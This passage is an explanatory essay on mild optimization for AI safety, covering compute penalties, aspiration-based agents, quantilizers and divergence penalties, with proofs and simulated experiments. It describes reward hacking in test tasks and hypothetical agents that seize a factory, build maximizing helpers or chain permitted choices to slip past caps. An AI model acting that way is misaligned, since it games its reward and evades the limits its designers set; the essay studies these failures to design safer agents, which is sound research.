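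How much safety that provides depends on whether harmful plans take more thought than harmless ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the intuition behind limiting optimization, which is that a system needs more optimization pressure to find a way of cheating than to find the behavior its designers wanted. This is often true, but the factory with the published passwords is an exception.

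A high price on computation also makes the agent worse at its job. The DeepMind paper predicts that limiting optimization will reduce performance significantly, because it restricts all the agent's planning and not just the dangerous part, and so doubts that the added safety will justify the loss. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues instead that a principled limit on optimization is necessary, because nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization becomes harmful. If so, the designer will also have trouble choosing the price, since the right setting lies just short of that point.

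The other defense is that every rule maximizes something. One of Armstrong's readers noted that an agent that only wants U to exceed some level is maximizing a second utility function, worth 1 above the level and 0 below it. This is correct, so being a maximizer doesn't by itself make a priced agent dangerous. But even a robot that only twitches maximizes some function, so the designer still has to ask which function the agent maximizes. The priced agent's function keeps rising with the probability of a pink car until that probability reaches 1.

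Designers can restrain a maximizer by changing what it expects from its actions. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies a learner whose true rewards always lie between 0 and 1 but which believes that a very large loss, −L, is also possible. Suppose L is 1,000 and the learner has been earning close to 1 at every step. If it thinks a new scheme has a 1 in 500 chance of causing the loss, the scheme has an expected loss of 2, more than a single step can earn. The learner therefore sticks to familiar strategies, and whenever the value it predicts drops below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes over.

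Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the learner's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks toward zero, and that its own optimizing never causes an event of any simply describable kind before a mentor has caused one of that kind. These are theorems about an idealized learner, not test results. But the imagined loss depends on what the agent does in the world, so it can change how the plans rank, which a penalty on computation can't do.

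### Agents that aim at a range

Some designers have dropped maximization as the goal. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, builds agents that try to bring a quantity to a set value or into a set range. The project calls this target an aspiration. Such an agent fails if it overshoots the target as well as if it falls short, so more is not better.

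The aspiration applies to the average, which is a weak restriction on its own. An AI that must paint one car on average could paint a million cars with probability one in a million and none otherwise. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give an algorithm that meets an aspiration step by step and leaves room to choose among the many ways of doing so.

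Suppose a taxi firm wants ten pink cars on average, and its agent must use one of two workshops. The small workshop can paint up to 8 cars, and the large one accepts only orders of 14 to 20. The agent first picks either workshop freely. If it picks the small one, it sets a target of 8, the closest that workshop can get to ten. It then picks a counterweight on the other side of ten, the large workshop with a target of 14. If it uses the small workshop with probability 2/3 and the large one with probability 1/3, the average is 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 14 = 10.

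The agent must also adjust its target when chance changes what is possible. Suppose its target is 10 cars, and its only workshop can paint 0 to 8 if the paint arrives late and 8 to 24 if it arrives early, with equal probability. The minimum averages 4 and the maximum averages 16, so 10 is halfway between them. The agent therefore aims for the midpoint of whichever range it gets, 4 cars or 16, and still averages 10. If it aimed for 10 in both cases, it would paint only 8 when the paint was late, and the average would be 9.

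Dima and colleagues prove that the method meets its aspiration in expectation if the aspiration is feasible and the agent's model of the world is accurate. The method also handles several quantities together, such as ten pieces of fruit in any mixture of apples and oranges for at most one euro each. Aspirations can also be probabilities, so the pink-car AI could aim for at least a 0.95 probability of a pink car and at most a 0.01 probability of damage to anyone else's car.

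Since many plans usually meet an aspiration, the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. It might favor actions close to what people normally do, or avoid situations where it could throw its surroundings into disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimizing any of these criteria, since that would bring back the search for extremes. Their agent chooses at random, using the criteria only to make some actions more likely than others.

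The published tests are small. In one run on a five-by-five grid, the agent tracked two quantities for ten steps, and its final target was still inside the original range. Dima and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities from one to eight, to count the trial policies the method needs to get started. For n quantities, the average was always less than 2n + 1, so fewer than 17 for eight quantities. This is evidence that the method is computationally practical, but it doesn't test whether the agent avoids harm.

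The guarantee assumes that someone has already given the agent a good model of its surroundings. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023) reports two months of experiments, by an intern working with Heitzig, on agents that learn by trial and error instead. The simplest version had a setting from 0, for the worst available action, to 1, for the best. In slot-machine problems, the agent's reward rose in proportion to the setting. In a grid game about boat racing the relation looked quadratic, and in a third environment it was even noisier. A designer therefore can't tell from the setting how close the agent is to maximizing, although an adjustable degree of mildness is meant to make that possible.

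Versions that aimed for a specified total reward did well in slot-machine problems but fell short in the grids, because aiming at a number is harder to learn than maximizing. Suppose two actions are really worth 10 and 8, and an agent partway through training estimates them at 5 and 4. A maximizer still chooses correctly, because the order is right. An agent aiming for 5 picks the first action and gets 10. The learning agents made this mistake. Their early estimates were too low, so they began each episode by maximizing, overshot the target, and later learned to avoid rewards toward the end of each episode to bring the total down. When one version trained ten times as long, for a million steps, its estimates became accurate enough that rescaling targets worked as well as the simpler method of subtracting the reward received so far.

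Satisficing itself is easier to learn in slot-machine problems. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies an agent that gives each option this value:

value = share of past trials × (average reward − satisfaction level)

Suppose the agent has tried one option 80 times with an average reward of 0.70, and another 20 times with an average of 0.75. If its satisfaction level is 0.60, the options score 0.08 and 0.03, so it stays with the first, although the second looks better. If the level is 0.80, they score −0.08 and −0.01, so it goes back to exploring the second, which it has tried less. If no option can reach the level, it never settles. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) extends the approach to problems where the best option depends on the situation. An agent of this kind can measure how far its rewards fall short of its own standard, but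 not how far they fall short of the best possible.

At an aspiration level of 0.60, this agent passes up an apparently better option that it could take without any more computation. A mild agent should do this, but an agent that only accounts for the cost of computation never would. However, this agent can only pull the arms of a slot machine, so it can't rewrite itself or build a helper. An aspiration agent that could build a helper and wanted ten pink cars would have no use for one that maximized the number of pink cars, because it would overshoot. A helper that maximized the certainty of ending up with exactly ten would suit it very well, and that helper would have the same reasons to keep working as the broomstick.

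## Quantilizers and penalties for departing from a base distribution

An agent whose goal is to get exactly ten pink cars may still go to extremes to be certain of getting them. In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed limiting how far an agent's choices can depart from ordinary behavior, whatever its goal. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

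Taylor's agent, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected utility and takes one at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks toward 0, it becomes a maximizer that can use only actions the base distribution contains.

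Suppose an agent can take one exotic action, worth 1, with a base probability of 0.01. Many ordinary actions, worth 0.5 each, share the remaining 0.99. If q = 0.1, the top tenth of the distribution consists of the exotic action and ordinary actions with a total probability of 0.09. The agent therefore takes the exotic action with probability 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1, while a maximizer would always take it.

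### Why the expected harm has a limit

Let p₀(a) be the base probability of an action a, and p(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Drawing from the top fraction divides the base probability of each action in it by q and gives every other action a probability of zero. If an action straddles the boundary, only the part inside counts. So for every action:

p(a) ≤ p₀(a) / q

Now let h(a) be any harm that the utility function leaves out, measured as a number that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all the actions gives:

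Σ p(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p₀(a) h(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. If the exotic action causes a hidden harm of 100 and the ordinary ones cause none, the expected harm is 1 for the base distribution, 10 for the quantilizer and 100 for the maximizer.

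The proof works for any h, so the designer doesn't have to know what the utility function has left out. Only an agent that obeys the cap on p(a) has this guarantee. If an agent took some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, and that action were the only harmful one, its expected harm would exceed the limit.

### A maximizer with a cap on its actions

Among all the rules that obey the cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility. The best rule gives the highest-ranked action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other rule leaves room under the cap for a better action while giving probability to a worse one, so moving some probability from the worse action to the better one would improve it. When the probabilities reach 1, the chosen actions have a total base probability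 of q, so the best rule is a quantilizer.

A quantilizer is therefore also a constrained maximizer. It is milder than an agent with a compute budget because its constraint applies to its actions. The budgeted agent could get around its limit by having another computer do the work, but for a quantilizer, getting help is an action with a base probability like any other. MIRI uses this point to answer the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer. If people hand a job like this to a maximizer one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 does so at most one time in 1,000, however well the maximizer would do. The protection weakens if people begin to routinely hand work to powerful optimizers.

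### Choosing the fraction

The car buyer from the search problem is a quantilizer if he takes the first car that scores at least 0.90. That car is a random draw from the top tenth of the market, so his q is 0.1. As before, the top 1 percent of deals are stolen cars. Suppose buying one harms him by 0.5, which his score doesn't count.

| q | Average score of the car | Chance that it is stolen | Average score minus harm |
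|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.495 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 5% | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 10% | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 20% | 0.875 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 100% | 0.495 |

The best q here is 0.1. In general, if k is the expected hidden harm of the base distribution, the buyer can count on at least 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest when q is √(2k). A designer who doesn't know k has to guess it to choose q.

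Quantilizing isn't always the best way to trade off score against hidden harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares the guarantees of three strategies: imitating human demonstrations, quantilizing them and maximizing the stated reward. If the part of performance that the reward leaves out can be very bad but only slightly good, quantilizing has the best guarantee. If it can be very good but only slightly bad, either imitation or maximizing does. If it can be extreme in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. Carey adds in a forum post, *When to use quantilization*, that imitation is often the safest choice even where quantilizing can help, because quantilizing is worthwhile only when some fairly common actions are much better than average.

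### A price on departing from the base distribution

A designer could instead let the agent depart as far as it likes and charge it for doing so. The usual measure of the departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / p₀(a) )

The logarithm measures how much more likely an action is under the agent's policy than under the base distribution, and D is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the agent's probabilities. D is zero when the agent copies the base distribution. If the agent always takes an action with a base probability of 0.01, D is ln 100, or about 4.6.

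The agent then chooses its probabilities to maximize:

Σ p(a) u(a) − (1/β) × D

Here u(a) is the expected utility of action a, and 1/β is the price of one unit of divergence. At the maximum, the agent can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another, so each action must be worth the same at the margin:

u(a) − (1/β) × [ ln( p(a) / p₀(a) ) + 1 ] = the same constant for every a

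Solving for p(a) gives:

p(a) = p₀(a) × e^(βu(a)) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of p₀(a) × e^(βu(a)) over all actions, makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 4, the exotic action has a weight of 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.55 and the ordinary actions have a combined weight of 0.99 × e² = 7.32, so the agent takes the exotic action with probability 0.55 / 7.86, or 0.07. When β is 20, that probability is 0.996.

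At β = 4 the penalized agent looks slightly more cautious than the quantilizer, which takes the exotic action with probability 0.10. But β and the utilities appear in the formula only as a product, so multiplying every utility by 5 has the same effect as raising β from 4 to 20.

| Utilities multiplied by | Probability of the exotic action with a cap (q = 0.1) | Probability with a price (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|
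| 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.10 | more than 0.9999 |

The quantilizer uses only the order of the utilities, so higher stakes don't affect it. It differs from a penalty on actions in the same way that a budget on computation differs from a price.

Whether a designer caps the divergence matters more than how they measure it. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of measures that ranges from the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the logarithm of the largest ratio p(a) / p₀(a). The quantilizer caps this ratio. An agent that is penalized for the ratio instead is also a quantilizer, but its q depends on the penalty, the base distribution and the utilities. In the example, a penalty of 0.25 makes the agent copy the base distribution and take the exotic action with probability 0.01. With the same penalty and utilities five times as large,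 it takes the exotic action every time.

A firm limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence is also weaker than a cap on each action, because the divergence is an average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a divergence of at most ln 10, or about 2.3, and takes an action with a base probability of one in a million at most once in 100,000 times. An agent limited only to a divergence of 2.3 could take that action about 20 percent of the time.

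### Paying for unusual actions instead of thought

Even a penalty on divergence can make the AI paint just the car outside after someone has published the factory's passwords, but no penalty on computation can. Taking over the factory then needs no more computation than painting the car, and it is worth 0.009999 more.

Now suppose that the base distribution describes how painters behave, and that one painter in a million would take over the factory. At β = 4, the agent would also do so about once in a million times, because e^(β × 0.009999) is only 1.04. The stakes would have to be about 350 times as high for it to be more likely to choose the factory than the car outside. The penalty depends on how unusual the action is, and publishing the passwords doesn't make taking over a factory more common.

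But the divergence penalty has also been used to represent the cost of thinking. Ortega and Braun (2012, final version 2013) proposed it as a model of bounded rationality in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. They treat a decision as a change from an agent's initial behavior to its final behavior, and assume that the cost of such a change depends only on probabilities, that the costs of successive changes add up, and that reaching a less probable state costs more. The only formula that satisfies all three assumptions is a constant times −log p. They compare this to compressing a gas of one molecule with a piston, where each halving of the volume takes the same amount of work. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making* (2021), which adds market feedback to the same approach, interprets the divergence as the cost of acquiring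 information.

So the formula measures how far a decision narrows the agent's choices, not how many steps a computer takes to do so. Ortega and Braun leave the relationship between their penalty and the running time and memory of actual algorithms for future work. The example of the AI with the passwords shows that the two can differ widely. The starting behavior can also be unsafe. If an agent habitually breaks into factories, the penalty discourages it from stopping.

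The two costs do agree for one way of thinking. Ortega and Braun describe an agent that draws options at random from its starting distribution, keeps the best one so far, and stops when its resources run out. The number of draws then serves as β. In the example, the best of ten draws is the exotic action with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 0.096, which is close to the quantilizer's 0.10. Ten draws can't make any action more than ten times as likely as it was in the starting distribution, so a compute budget also limits how much more likely this agent can make any action. A comment on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends this method for approximating a quantilizer.

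A price per draw doesn't have this effect, because at high enough stakes the agent keeps drawing until it finds the exotic action.

### When the base distribution is a poor guide

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. If that distribution is modeled on office workers, and one in five of them sends confidential files to the wrong person, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 could do so every time without exceeding its cap. MIRI lists this dependence first among the limits of Taylor's proposal.

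A related difficulty is that ordinary actions may have large effects that nobody notices. Suppose that half of all ordinary actions eventually do 100 units of good and half do 100 units of harm, through long chains of accidents. Picking ordinary actions at random does no net harm on average, because the good cancels out the harm. But the bound covers only the harm, not the net effect. The tenth of actions that rank highest by the agent's utility function could all be harmful, and an agent picking from that tenth would do 100 units of harm every time.

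People can't usually foresee such accidents, so for them the good and the harm cancel in expectation. The problem is serious for an agent that can predict which actions turn out well, if its utility function favors the wrong ones. Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in this case, and MIRI left open whether some variant could handle it.

### Many choices in a row

The bound applies to a single draw. Suppose an agent makes two independent choices, using a q of 1/8 for each. Under the base distribution, both would fall in their top eighth one time in 64. The agent's choices always do, so a harm that occurs only when both are in the top eighth becomes 64 times as likely, rather than 8.

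With enough choices, a cap on each one barely limits what they can do together. Suppose a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the base distribution is a coin flip. With q at 1/2, the cap allows either decision every time. If another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and later runs the record as a program, the trader could write any program without ever exceeding its cap. A quantilizer that really chose at random would not do this, but the cap doesn't rule it out.

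Treating the whole series as one action and drawing from the top fraction of possible series restores the bound but gives up most of the benefit. Suppose an agent makes 100 choices, each among options whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Choosing at random gives an average total of 50. Using a q of 1/8 for each choice gives about 94, while using a single q of 1/8 for the whole series gives about 55.

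Another option is to keep separate draws and assume that harm adds up across choices. Each choice then does at most 1/q times its usual harm, so the total harm is also at most 1/q times its usual amount. For a finite Markov decision process, a similar method penalizes the largest increase in how often the agent reaches any state, and an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. Both methods fail for the trading program, where no single trade does any harm.

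### Goals that ordinary behavior rarely reaches

A quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability under its base distribution, however useful the action is. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way people do. Its best imitation of a person filling in the grid almost never produces a solution. If the imitation succeeds once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 succeeds at most once in 100,000. Solving the puzzle every time requires a q of one in a million, and the bound on expected harm is then a million times the expected harm under the base distribution.

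Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, applies quantilization to models that imitate human output. He argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it draws from to the extent that it is more powerful. It also takes a lot of computation, since approximating a q of one in a million by sampling requires about a million samples. A designer could start from a better base distribution, such as the work of unusually capable people, but such people are also better at doing harm.

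Taylor suggested guaranteeing a low impact only within a chosen domain, so that the agent could have a large effect elsewhere. Another reply is to use quantilizers for jobs well within ordinary behavior, such as painting one car pink, where doing as well as a good painter is enough. Splitting a hard job into easy steps would also let a quantilizer do it, but the caps on the separate steps would multiply, and the trading program exploits this weakness.

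### Tests in simulated worlds

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, tested quantilization in a small grid. One, two or four goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9, and a corrupt tile appeared to give 1 but was worth 0. A standard learning agent got stuck on the corrupt tile. After a million steps, the quantilizing agent had a similar apparent reward to the standard agent and a much higher true reward, though its true reward varied much more between runs. The best setting for the quantilizer changed with the number of goal tiles, so a designer would have to know something about the grid to choose it.

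Carey used harder tasks and recordings of people playing. In each, the agent received a reward that only partly matched what the designer wanted.

| Task | What the agent's reward measured | What the designer wanted | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car was | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | How far the robot leaned forward | Hopping far without falling | 3,835 |
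| Video Pinball | The game score | A high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

The maximizing agents exploited the reward in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. Carey's quantilizers learned by imitating only the recordings with the highest rewards, and they outperformed the maximizers by the designer's standard in each task.

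The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation of all the recordings. With q at 0.01, which left only about 38 recordings to copy, the Hopper quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator. Larger values of q made little difference in Hopper, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theory offers a guarantee only in Pinball, and Carey points out that it applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas these agents only approximated one from a limited number of recordings.

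The tests therefore support quantilizing as a safer choice than maximizing a flawed reward, but they give little evidence that it improves on copying people. They also don't show how to build a quantilizer for tasks where nobody has recordings and drawing samples is too slow. In a discussion published by Forethought, a research organization, an author of a proposal for risk-averse AI liked the idea but called training a quantilizer an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* likewise describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design.
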